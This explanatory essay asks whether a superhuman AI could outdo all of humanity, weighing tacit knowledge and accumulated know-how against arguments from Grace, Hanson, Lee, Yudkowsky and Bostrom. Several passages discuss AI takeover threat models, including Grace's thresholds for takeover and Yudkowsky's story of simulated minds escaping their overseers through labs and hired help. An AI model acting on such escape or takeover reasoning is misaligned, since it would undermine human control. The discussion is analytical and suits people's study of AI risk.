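# Would a superhuman AI outperform all of humanity? Tacit knowledge and accumulated know-how as a limit

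## What is being compared, and what tacit knowledge is

An AI is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than the best individual person. Writers on the future of AI often move from that claim to the much stronger one that a sufficiently superhuman AI would be more capable than humanity as a whole. No one can build a jet engine from ore or run a hospital alone. People do these things together by dividing the work and using tools, plants, routines and skills inherited from earlier generations. Much of that inheritance has never been written down. Philosophers and sociologists call the unwritten part tacit knowledge, and it is a main reason to doubt that an AI that out-thinks every individual would also outperform all of them together. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI forecaster Katja Grace have argued that accumulated know-how, more than reasoning ability, is the bottleneck.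 Others expect AI to surpass humanity despite it. In either case, the answer depends heavily on what exactly the AI is compared with.

### Three bars

There are at least three candidates:

- the best individual at the task, working alone
- the best organised team, with its instruments, software and plant
- all people together, with their organisations and the whole stock of practical knowledge they have inherited

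Early definitions of superintelligence compare the machine with the best individual human. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, credits with perhaps the first statement of the idea, wrote in 1965 of a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's own first definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community. He granted that these can do things no individual can, but argued that they are not intellects and that they do worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. The exclusion is reasonable in a definition of an intellect, but it leaves out the rivals that matter at the two higher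 bars. An AI could meet the 1998 definition and still be worse than a well-run aircraft manufacturer at producing aircraft.

*AI as IA* (2025) quotes Bostrom's better-known 2014 definition of a superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. "Humans" could mean individuals or people collectively, and is usually read as individuals. "Cognitive performance" also leaves out the part of a task that consists of making something.

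Forecasts have often compared AI with individual people too. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an expert survey whose results Bostrom had already published in 2014. One question assumed that AI could already do most jobs as well as a typical person. It asked how likely it was that this would be followed by machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. "Every human" here refers to people individually, so these numbers aren't a forecast of machines outperforming humanity as a whole.

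More recent definitions set a higher bar. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the term artificial superintelligence for a system that beats large collectives of human experts at virtually everything people do. The comparison is with the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the entire human population, could hypothetically achieve. This standard is demanding, but it is lenient in one respect, because a newly assembled group would lack the routines that a long-standing team has worked out over decades.

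*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) turns the team bar into a measurement. For each family of $n$ tasks, it compares the AI's average quality $q_A$ with that of a panel of experts, $q_H$, and divides the lead by its standard error:

$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the spread of the task-by-task differences. The AI counts as ahead in that family if $m$ reaches a threshold such as 2. The top level of the scale requires it to be ahead in every family, along with sustained self-improvement and near-perfect scores for coordination and for physical action. However, $m$ grows with the number of tasks. Suppose the AI leads by an average of 1 point, with a spread of 10 points. With 100 tasks, $m$ is 1 and the AI fails; with 400 tasks and the same lead and spread, $m$ is 2 and it passes. The formula therefore tests whether a lead is real, but gives little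 indication of its size. The experts also work under the same constraints as the AI, including infrastructure and price caps. This makes the test fair but removes much of what a real organisation brings to its work.

Bostrom's book also calls the highest bar "strong superintelligence", a level far above the combined intelligence of present-day humanity. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, Bostrom expects an AI to reach human level first, then a point at which its own work drives most of its further improvement, then the level of all human civilisation, and finally strong superintelligence. Bostrom defined the human and civilisational levels as they stood in 2014. Readers objected at the time that these levels should rise as people get better tools, and the objection is stronger now that many of the new tools are AI. Anyone comparing an AI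 with humanity therefore has to specify whether humanity may use earlier AI models.

In 2026 Raymond Arnold, who writes about AI risk, proposed separate names for the different things people called superintelligence. An "overwhelming superintelligence" is vastly more capable than humanity as a whole. A moderate one is smarter than any human, and Arnold does not think building it must be catastrophic. Some readers replied that an AI would not have to be smarter than humanity to defeat it, since humanity might muster only a fraction of its power and much would depend on its countermeasures. That seems right, but defeating humanity is different from being able to do everything humanity can do. An AI might win a conflict and be unable to keep the power stations running afterwards.

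### One system or many, with or without what people know

Two further choices change the answer at every bar. One is whether "the AI" means a single running system or a great many copies. Copies are cheap compared with people, so it is tempting to assume that a million of them simply are a new humanity. *Superminds Test* (2026) gives a definition that shows what is missing. Let $f_i(x)$ be what agent $i$ produces alone on problem $x$, and let $g$ be what the group produces, given some structure of interaction $\mathcal{I}$. The group has collective intelligence if

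$$g(f_1, \ldots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_i f_i(x)$$

that is, if it beats its own best member. Nothing guarantees this. Agents that never read one another's output are just $n$ independent agents, however capable each one is. Humanity's $\mathcal{I}$ includes schools, apprenticeships, markets, journals and firms, and people took a very long time to arrive at it. A population of copies could borrow some of these arrangements and would have some advantages of its own (exact copying of skills, for one), but adding copies doesn't by itself supply them.

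The other choice is whether the AI may draw on what humanity already knows. *Superintelligence 6* lists the writings of human civilisation among the things that might let a new AI improve fast, since it could read the whole internet. One reader answered that an AI would presumably have read most of it on the way to human level, so little sudden gain would be left. Another doubted that reading was enough, because people learn a trade largely through practice and its setbacks. Access also comes in degrees. An AI might have the books, or the books and a factory's internal records, or all that plus technicians who answer its questions, or control of the factory itself. At the far end of this range, the AI is using human know-how rather than competing with it.

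Suppose workers are making the main mirror of a large telescope. It is several metres across, and its surface must stay within a few tens of nanometres of the intended curve. They cast a glass blank, cool it slowly, grind it and polish it. Then they measure the surface with light and polish again wherever it is still too high.

An AI with a polishing robot could well beat the best optician working alone, since much of the difficulty lies in calculating where to polish next. An optical workshop would be harder to beat, because it has machines that its staff have adjusted over many mirrors, and people who know how a batch of polishing pitch behaves on a warm day. The same AI would almost certainly lose to humanity as a whole, because it would also have to match the glassmakers, the suppliers of abrasives, the builders of vacuum chambers for the reflective coating, and all of their suppliers.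 Providing all of this itself would mean rebuilding a fair part of industrial civilisation. Running a thousand copies of the AI would help with the calculations but would not make the glass blank cool any sooner. If the AI simply runs the existing workshop, the mirror is a joint product, so the useful comparison is between the workshop with the AI and the workshop without it.

### Knowing more than one can tell

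If the manuals contained everything the people in the workshop knew, most of this difficulty would disappear for an AI that can read. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has recorded in words, diagrams or code, so that others can learn it without meeting that person. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not recorded, or cannot record.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example of this, as Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) retell it in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, was that people can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how they do it. The police can get a likeness from a witness with an Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, but only because the witness can already match each drawing to the remembered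 face, a skill the witness does not put into words.

Polanyi explained this by the way attention works. In the article *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, he distinguished focal awareness, which people have of the thing they are attending to, from subsidiary awareness, which they have of the clues they rely on while attending to it. Someone who recognises a face has subsidiary awareness of the nose, which looks different when seen by itself. Polanyi also gave the example of a pianist who falters after starting to attend to the fingers. Asking experts to describe what they do therefore moves their attention to the parts, and what they then report may differ from what they were using.

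Polanyi went further and held that all knowledge is "either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge". On this view, a manual helps only a reader who can already do a great deal. Later writers disagree about how much can be written down. In Chuma and colleagues' survey of the debate, the management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi hold that people can make much of their know-how explicit through metaphors, analogies and models. Tsoukas replies that skilled knowing can be displayed and discussed but not converted into explicit form. The argument has gone on so long partly because "tacit" covers several different things.

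### Collins's three kinds

Harry Collins, a sociologist who began by studying how laboratories learned to build a new type of laser, has done the most to separate the kinds of tacit knowledge. He distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken for ordinary reasons. Someone may be keeping a secret, or the expert may not realise what the learner needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". For example, a technician who always leaves the glass overnight before measuring it may never mention this because it hasn't occurred to her that anyone would do otherwise. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book on the subject, Taber (2013) objects that this isn't really tacit knowledge, because the technician knows the fact and the learner is merely ignorant of it. Taber is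 probably right about the term, but the outsider is stuck whether or not the knowledge counts as tacit. Collins keeps the category because, until someone speaks up, this knowledge looks and feels just like the other two kinds.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. The standard example is riding a bicycle. Taber uses walking, which people do without being able to list the muscle contractions involved. Collins thinks science can in principle explain such skills completely, but a rider cannot work through the physics before falling over. He mentions cycling on the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly, to show that how far people can put a rule into practice depends on their bodies.

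The collective kind belongs to a community, and people get it by living in one. Machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but Collins argues that they can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be good, because that standard belongs to the people who eat bread. Similarly, a martial artist could use a baseball bat to beat an opponent, but everyone in the sport would know that this was not a win. Taber summarises Collins as saying that the knowledge is in society and individuals live off it rather like parasites.

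Most real skills mix the three (the baker also has trained hands and some tips she has never passed on), so it makes little sense to label a whole trade as one kind. The distinction still matters a great deal for AI. Relational knowledge is missing from the written record, but an AI could get it by asking the right person, or from anyone who wrote it down. The main difficulty is that neither the AI nor the person may know what to ask. Somatic knowledge doesn't have to be put into words, because a machine might learn the skill from recordings, sensor readings or its own attempts, or do the job in a way that doesn't need a human body. Collective knowledge is the kind Collins thinks machines lack, because they do not share human social life. It also bears most directly on the highest bar, because if some know-how belongs to no single person, an AI could surpass every person in turn and still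 not have it.

Taber doubts this last step, arguing that if people can pick up the cues that tell them what a situation calls for, someone could in principle identify those cues and program them into a machine. Collins himself says only that no one can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", and he allows that some genius may explain the social tomorrow. Neither of them dwells on the possibility that a machine might acquire a standard nobody can spell out, as children do. To rule that out, Collins needs the further claim that a learner must belong to the community to acquire the standard, and that exposure to what the community says and does is not enough.

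### Too much to write down, or the wrong shape for rules

Quan Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, rejects Collins's view that the rules for riding a bicycle exist and people are merely too slow to use them. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, the butcher of an ancient Chinese parable. The right angle of the wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke, which depended on the angle of the wrist. Cheng argues that no list of if-then rules, however long, can capture this skill, because the rules are discrete and these interdependent quantities all vary continuously.

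Cheng's main evidence is the history of expert systems, the programs of the 1980s for which engineers interviewed specialists and coded their answers as rules. These systems did disappoint, but Bostrom gives more ordinary reasons. The small ones brought little benefit, and the large ones were expensive to build, check and keep up to date. Those reasons fit the view that there was too much to write down. Cheng's claim that writing such knowledge down is impossible in principle also seems too strong. Physicists routinely write equations for continuously coupled quantities, such as those in the motion of a bicycle. A neural network that has learned a skill is itself a finite list of numbers in a computer's memory, which anyone can copy even though no one can read the skill from it.

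A weaker version of Cheng's point still holds, namely that rules elicited in interviews convey this sort of skill poorly and that practice, or training on examples, works better. This diagnosis is more favorable to AI than Collins's, because today's leading AI systems learn from examples instead of running on rules. A limit on what rules can express therefore doesn't hold them back, though the limit Collins describes, which comes from standing outside human society, would still apply to them.

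## The case that accumulated know-how is the bottleneck

A machine that learns from examples may well pick up skills that nobody can put into words. Whether it would then be a match for all of humanity depends on how much of what humanity can do rests on inherited know-how, and on whether an AI could get that know-how by thinking or by reading. The case for a bottleneck goes roughly like this:

1. What people can do in the world comes mostly from accumulated know-how, and only to a small extent from how well any one person reasons.
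2. Much of that know-how is a mass of specific detail that nobody could derive from general principles.
3. Much of it is tacit, or sits unrecorded with the people and organisations that use it, so reading does not supply it.
4. Therefore, an AI that merely reasons better than every person will not match what humanity can do.

No single author makes the whole argument. The first premise comes from Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The second comes from Hanson, mainly in *Irreducible Detail* on his blog Overcoming Bias. Much of the third comes from the journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* on the site Understanding AI. All three were mainly arguing against the idea that an AI could suddenly take over the world, so they were defending a narrower claim than the conclusion above.

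The argument assumes that an AI could neither work out all the know-how by reasoning nor learn it all by reading, since either ability would remove the bottleneck. An AI could still gain know-how as people do, by working with the materials and with others who already have it, so much depends on how long that would take.

### Alice and Bob

Grace compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can easily get drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. The intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them produced much of what Bob has. Bob also benefits from better coordination through banks and instant messaging, whereas people in Alice's time might have managed an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace concludes that human-level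 intelligence with no society behind it yields almost nothing, only "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

Within a single society, Grace argues, a person's work gets them a small share of the technology that the society already has. Someone twice as clever gets a larger share of the same technology, rather than technology that is twice as good. She notes that today's geniuses live much like everyone else. In her view, people who expect a somewhat superhuman AI to have somewhat superhuman technology are confusing what a person does with what a society does. She gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician of legendary ability. If it takes that many people to make a new weapon, then expecting an entity somewhat smarter than one person to make a better one is "off by a factor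 of about a hundred thousand".

That factor is a headcount, so it is only right if people's contributions add up. Let $a_i$ be what person $i$ can contribute and $Y$ what the society of $N$ people achieves. Two extreme cases are

$$Y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y = \max_i a_i$$

If a society's ability is the sum of its members' abilities, an AI worth two people adds 0.002% to a society of a hundred thousand equal contributors. If it is the maximum, the same AI is twice as good as the whole society. Grace gives an example of the second case in a footnote, in which several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve a 10. Society then can't solve a 10 either, so the first AI to do so overtakes everyone, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. Most projects fall somewhere between these extremes. Much of the Manhattan Project's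 workforce built and ran industrial plants, while a far smaller group did the physics. To match the design work alone, an AI should need to be worth far fewer than a hundred thousand people, though the design would have been useless without the plants.

The comparison with Alice is limited too, because it varies know-how enormously but intelligence only within the human range. It can't show what intelligence far outside that range would do. Grace offers some evidence that intelligence is a modest advantage, such as an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. But wages are a poor measure of that advantage if, as Grace thinks, discoveries mostly go into a common stock, because the people who make them then capture little of their value.

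Grace's best guess, however, is that AI systems will easily do better than people at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating with one another. If so, tracing human power to shared know-how makes AI look like a stronger competitor, because AI could make better use of that know-how. She isn't certain, because people also inherit know-how by copying habits, learning from others in person, and taking over things that other people made. Someone who owns a factory benefits from the thinking that went into it, even with no record of that thinking. Grace expects that AI systems could use these sources too if people gave them the same opportunities, but people might not. An AI with no job, legal rights or money of its own would struggle to use most of what a society has to offer.

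### A mass of detail

Accumulated know-how would matter little if a clever enough newcomer could reinvent it all from first principles. Hanson doubts that anyone could, because the best theories in some fields imply that theory has limits. If thermodynamics is right, nobody will ever find an easy way to learn the exact state of a physical system. Finance theory suggests that people can rarely predict the returns on a particular asset, because the ability would be so valuable that few could have it for long. No general method seems likely to break every code, so codebreakers need to know many specific things about particular codes. The details of most inventions are similarly hard to foresee, or people would already be profiting from them. An ecologist who wants to predict one species in a forest has to know a lot about the others it has adapted to.

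Hanson adds intelligence to this list. He thinks brains and ordinary software are clever mainly because they contain many tools, or modules, each useful for a range of tasks but not all. He also thinks having more and better modules matters more than the overall plan for combining them.

These examples support the premise unevenly. A reader of the essay pointed out that some involve a constant limit, while others involve a contest in which each new theory changes the thing it was meant to predict. Asset prices are hard to predict partly because traders are fairly evenly matched, and a code is safe against the attackers its designers had in mind. A much more capable AI might do well in either case, at least until others caught up. The forest is different because even a very clever ecologist would have to get the facts from the forest itself.

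Hanson thinks innovation works in the same piecemeal way. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that most innovation consists of many small advances, with a few bigger ones from time to time. He gave the example of the best locomotive available in each year from about 1800. The largest jumps in performance make up only a small part of the total improvement. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work.

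This is why Hanson doubts that one project could out-innovate the rest of the world, a point he had been arguing since 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks it could. Reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Overcoming Bias, he asked what would give a small project such a lead when everyone else is already innovating as well as they can. If better software makes it easier to write better software, that helps people outside the project too. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it couldn't sell them and would have less money to make new ones. And a system that innovates well in many areas probably needs thousands of good modules, more than a project the size of the Manhattan Project could improve. Hanson likens expecting this of one project to hearing in the year 1000 that industry is coming and involves iron and coal, and picturing a blacksmith forging it.

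Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a later version of Hanson's argument, which gives fifteen reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. One is that people seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture, with only modestly different brains. The list is very compressed, and a commenter complained that the works Hanson cites don't support the claims nearly as strongly as his wording suggests. Muehlhauser agreed.

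Some of Hanson's evidence has also become less convincing. He relied partly on his nine years as an AI researcher, ending in the 1990s, during which he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference. In 2019 he still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Since then, a single method, training a large neural network on an enormous amount of text, has improved many abilities together. The 2020 OpenAI paper that did much to popularise this method, as Lee describes it, found that larger models predicted text better, while details of the network's shape hardly mattered within a wide range. This partly vindicates Hanson, since a mass of detail did count for more than clever architecture. But training picked up that detail from the data in bulk, so nobody had to build thousands of modules one at a time, and a project with enough data and computing power could improve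 at many tasks at once.

Rivals can use the same recipe, so Hanson's doubt about a single project still applies. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argues that advances rarely arrive in one big lump, rarely improve abilities broadly, and rarely stay secret within one project for long. An advance with all three features should be rarer still. But the features may occur together, because a project that had made a large, broad advance would have an unusually good reason to keep it secret.

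### Knowledge in other people's hands

Lee thinks the success of chess programs, which went from matching the best players to far surpassing them, misled people into expecting the same everywhere. A chess program has complete information and simple rules, so more computing power can always make it stronger. Knowledge matters at least as much as computing power for inventing a technology or running an organisation. A physics student who reached the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks would not become superhuman by reading 200. One kind of knowledge also can't stand in for another. Knowing a lot about French literature won't help an AI design rockets. Lee therefore expects rocket companies or their partners to make the best AI for designing rockets, chip companies to do the same for chips, and power to stay widely spread. Defence contractors know how to manufacture weapons and are unlikely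 to teach a rogue AI.

This reasoning has a gap. French literature doesn't help with rockets, but a single system can know about both, as large language models already do. A general-purpose AI lacks a rocket company's know-how because the company owns it and hasn't published it, and a contract, an acquisition or a theft could give the AI access. The textbook example is right about a student who only reads, but a machine that can check its own answers, as in a game or a proof, can keep improving after it runs out of textbooks.

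Lee takes the idea of dispersed knowledge from *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), an economist's critique of central planning. Hayek granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper earns a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived opportunities. Someone on a factory floor knows that a certain machine is idle. Hayek argued that statistics can't convey such knowledge to a planning office, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location, quality and other respects, and the decision may depend on those differences. The planner therefore has to leave the decision to the "man on the spot".

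That person also needs information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Little of this knowledge is tacit in the sense of being hard to put into words. The shipper could easily say which ship has room. It is hard to collect because there is so much of it, in so many places, and most of it will be out of date next week. Hayek's argument is therefore a good objection to one AI running an economy from a data centre based on what it has read, but a poor one to many AIs that each work on the spot and respond to prices, as people do.

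AI might make even central planning less hopeless. In an April 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of the start-up Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, noted that people have to observe and think in the same place. An AI system could gather observations everywhere and process them centrally. But a richer economy would be harder to plan. Patel suggested that Apple, with its present computers, could probably run the economy of the ancient city of Uruk but not today's world economy.

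In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), a post on the blog Wyclif's Dust, David Hugh-Jones argues from Polanyi's kind of tacit knowledge. He points out that nobody knows much about how tacit skills carry over between jobs. A town planner from Leeds might have a good deal to learn in Bristol, and a trader might have to relearn the job at a fund with a different approach. People spend years specialising, and if AI is similar, even a system with superhuman reasoning would master occupations one by one, in what Hugh-Jones calls a slow grind.

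This may well be right, but AI would have to go through the slow work of learning a job far fewer times than people do. Every new lawyer has to learn the job more or less from the beginning, whereas once one AI has learned it, every copy can have the skill.

### Details that only show up close

Ege Erdil, Besiroglu's co-founder, argued to Patel that know-how can't be derived, because the real world contains so much detail that people can't reason about it and have to see it. The two founders also think that histories of technology give too much credit to ideas. Nobody in 2005 had a sketch of the 2025 solar panel, which came out of years of building panels, learning from them and getting better materials. The idea of a light bulb is simply to make something hot enough to glow, but Edison still had to try many filaments, and then build power stations and lines, because American homes around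 1880 had no electricity.

Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless reach a very different conclusion from Lee's. They expect the economy to grow by about 30% a year once AI can substitute for human workers, up from about 3%. The number of AI workers would grow along with the machines they use, and a larger economy would build more things and run more experiments, which would reveal more detail. They don't expect this growth to come from a brilliant machine thinking on its own, and they think AI would do better to work within existing supply chains than to set up a separate economy on an island. They therefore see the need to see the details as a reason to spread AI widely rather than to expect it to stall.

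In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) gives another version of the argument, asking why Archimedes, who derived the volume of the sphere and laid foundations for integral calculus, did not also produce the theory of relativity or prove Fermat's Last Theorem (a statement about whole numbers that mathematicians proved in the 1990s). Archimedes seems to have been intelligent enough, but Luuk argues that he lacked everything that came in between, such as algebraic notation, the planetary observations of Brahe and Kepler, calculus, and the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to find the effect of the Earth's motion on light that physicists expected.

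On Luuk's illustrative scale, prehistoric knowledge is at step 0, Archimedes at roughly 150, Leibniz at 600, Einstein at 950 and relativity at 1,000. Luuk thinks nobody could climb hundreds of steps in a lifetime, and that a superhuman AI couldn't either. However well it reasoned, it could not settle the structure of DNA from what people knew before crystallography.

### Not yet derived, or not derivable

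The fact that Archimedes did not derive these things doesn't show that nobody could have. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs no observation of the world. Algebra and calculus don't strictly need any either, although problems in astronomy and mechanics gave people reasons to develop them. Archimedes didn't live long enough to work through the very long chain of reasoning involved. That obstacle is much weaker for an AI that thinks a thousand times faster or works as a thousand copies. The Michelson–Morley result, however, required an experiment, because physicists had respectable theories that predicted a different outcome.

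Luuk accepts that mathematics is an exception, but replies that reasoning about the physical world yields only candidates for knowledge. Luuk's example is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. The prediction was correct throughout those 48 years, and anyone who had needed to bet on it in 1970 would have done well to bet in favour. But the theory did not predict the particle's mass, which an engineer might have needed and which physicists learned only by measuring it.

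So the premise about detail holds for facts that nobody has measured and that existing records don't imply. It is unproven for everything else people learned by trial and error, and no one knows how much that is. This is hard to settle from history, because people who could try something had little reason to find out how far they would have got without trying. Luuk's definition of intelligence suggests a better test. Two systems receive the same recorded knowledge and the same computing budget, and each submits a ranked list of hypotheses. The more intelligent system is the one whose hypotheses do better when experimenters check them, with more weight given to those near the top. Researchers could give a system only what people knew in some past year and count how many later discoveries it proposed.

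An AI might also do without humanity's particular know-how by reaching the same result with a different method. When Lee asked Bostrom about the trial and error that new technology seems to require, Bostrom answered that a smarter designer would see more of the possible designs and could choose one that works regardless of the details nobody has measured. He compared this to Lego bricks, which click into place without anyone measuring them. Lee was not persuaded, and cited Edison's saying that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. Lego is a slightly weak example, because the bricks click so reliably only when the factory moulds them to very fine tolerances. Still, the idea seems sound, and how much it helps depends on how often such designs exist.

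### One AI, many AIs, or only the pace

The argument is most convincing against a single AI that works alone or with a small team. Such a system would have to replace what a very large number of people contribute, and it couldn't see most of the details those people deal with. Grace, Hanson and Lee all had something like this in mind.

Grace accepts that a large population of AIs could make up her factor of a hundred thousand by running enough copies. She thinks AI systems probably can't take over the world if their total capability is only slightly above von Neumann's, but probably can if it matches that of a million present-day civilisations. The copies still wouldn't know what is in a rocket company's files or how to do what its technicians do by hand. But if the company let some of them work there, they could share what they learned with the other copies. Erdil and Patel both regard this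 kind of replication as a major advantage over human firms, which lose their best teams as people leave, grow old or die.

Even so, learning on the job takes time, and Luuk offers a simple model of how much of that time intelligence can save. A researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction $r$ would lead to progress. With probability $\beta$, which stands for intelligence, the researcher picks the best one, and otherwise picks at random. The chance that the next test is productive is then

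$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

Suppose a superhuman researcher has $\beta = 0.9$ and an ordinary one has $\beta = 0.1$. The first makes progress faster by a factor of

$$M = \frac{0.9 + 0.1\,r}{0.1 + 0.9\,r}$$

If half the hypotheses are productive, $M$ is about 1.7, because even a random choice often works. If one in a hundred is productive, $M$ is about 8.3. $M$ never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two values of $\beta$. Each test also takes as long as it did before. In Luuk's simulations, where a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one, a researcher who always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to find everything with physical tests and 9.4 with digital ones.

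This model shows that when each necessary test is slow, choosing tests better can't make progress arbitrarily fast. It can't be evidence that know-how is impossible to derive by reasoning, because Luuk built it without any way to gain knowledge by reasoning alone. The cap can also be large. The superhuman researcher could in principle be 1,000 times faster than one with $\beta = 0.0009$, and nobody knows what values of $\beta$ would describe real people or machines. The model also leaves out running many tests at once, which a population of AIs could do if it had the laboratories.

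A delay is much weaker than a permanent limit, and none of these authors defends a permanent limit. Hanson finds it plausible that machines will eventually be better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and Lee says that people have no "special sauce". A permanent limit would require something like Collins's claim that some know-how is open only to members of human society. Otherwise, a population of AIs that people let into their factories, laboratories and markets should eventually learn the know-how there.

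By then it may be hard to say which side is ahead. Grace expects AI systems or their owners to sell the systems' work, which would add the results to the same stock that everyone draws on. People's own tools would also be improving. In her example, an AI agent that makes pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who already had image generators.

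## The case that AI would surpass humanity anyway

People who expect AI to surpass humanity anyway have two independent reasons. Some, most famously Yudkowsky, think that a good enough reasoner could do without much of humanity's know-how because it would need far less experience to work things out. Others expect AI systems to learn that know-how and then add to it faster than people can, even if each system is no cleverer than a capable person.

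### Reasoning in place of know-how

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in blog posts in late 2008, which fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its own tools, keep the improvements to itself, and then suddenly dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw early on that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team on that plan for years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few extra ideas would have saved it, because useful tools also take "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

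Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart differed from earlier cases in which something did take over the world, such as the human brain, mainly in "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further improvement. Engelbart's tools helped his staff build better tools but left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be improving the designer.

A simple sum shows where the two men differ. Suppose each unit of improvement makes possible $k$ further units, each of which makes possible another $k$, and so on. The total is

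$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \ldots = \frac{1}{1-k} \qquad \text{if } k < 1$$

With $k = 0.5$ the total is 2, and with $k = 0.9$ it is 10. If $k$ is 1 or more, improvement continues until something else runs out. Hanson in effect expects $k$ to be well below 1 for any small team, because most of the insights the team needs come from outside. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could get past 1. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs should accumulate advantages faster than human teams do.

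Even if Yudkowsky is right about this, the resulting AI would be a much better reasoner but would not necessarily know how to make a jet engine. His argument also requires that such a reasoner could get by on far less evidence than people use, which he had defended in a May 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*.

### The falling apple

The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand. One day the stars begin to change in brightness, one every second as seen from Earth, and each change gives one bit (brighter or dimmer). After about a month and a half, people have 4,194,304 bits, which fit neatly into a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits in each cell. They work on the grid for years, and their best theory is that it is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. To check that they aren't fitting patterns to noise,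 they show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives, in which some of the objects have moved slightly. A third shows how the movements are changing, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

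He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from data. An extra bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, so $n$ bits can at best single out one of $2^n$ equally likely hypotheses. Repetitive data convey less than their length suggests. And if the data $D$ are unrelated to some quantity $q$, so that

$$P(q \mid D) = P(q),$$

then no amount of thought about $D$ will help anyone find $q$. But Yudkowsky thinks this limit is enormously far above anything people achieve. The ideal he has in mind is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could represent, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates on the data. It would need infinite computing power. Yudkowsky seems right that people are nowhere near the limit, but this says little about how close a physical machine could get.

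The video of the apple might put general relativity on the list of hypotheses, but it couldn't show that the theory is true. Newton's theory and Einstein's make nearly identical predictions for a falling apple, and the difference is far too small for a webcam to detect. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, and allows that Newtonian mechanics might still be the leading hypothesis at that point.

His characters also have a great deal of time. In the second half of the story, they turn out to be living in a simulation and set about escaping. This takes three days for the aliens running the simulation and half a billion years for the characters, so the characters think about 60 billion times faster. Even so, to escape they need the aliens' existing experiments, equipment and labor as well as inference. Once they get onto the aliens' internet, they read some of the aliens' physics papers, send orders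 to laboratories that make the equivalent of proteins, and pay somebody to mix the vials.

### Designs that tolerate ignorance

An AI could also need fewer facts by choosing designs that work regardless of the details it hasn't measured. Bostrom made this point with a Lego comparison in Understanding AI, while discussing nanotechnology (machines built to atomic precision) with Lee.

To put this more exactly, let $\theta$ stand for the quantities nobody has measured, and let $W(x)$ be the set of values for which design $x$ works. An ordinary engineer measures $\theta$ and then picks a design to suit. Bostrom's designer picks the $x$ with the highest value of

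$$P(\theta \in W(x))$$

and skips the measurement. Engineers already do this to some extent whenever they add a safety margin.

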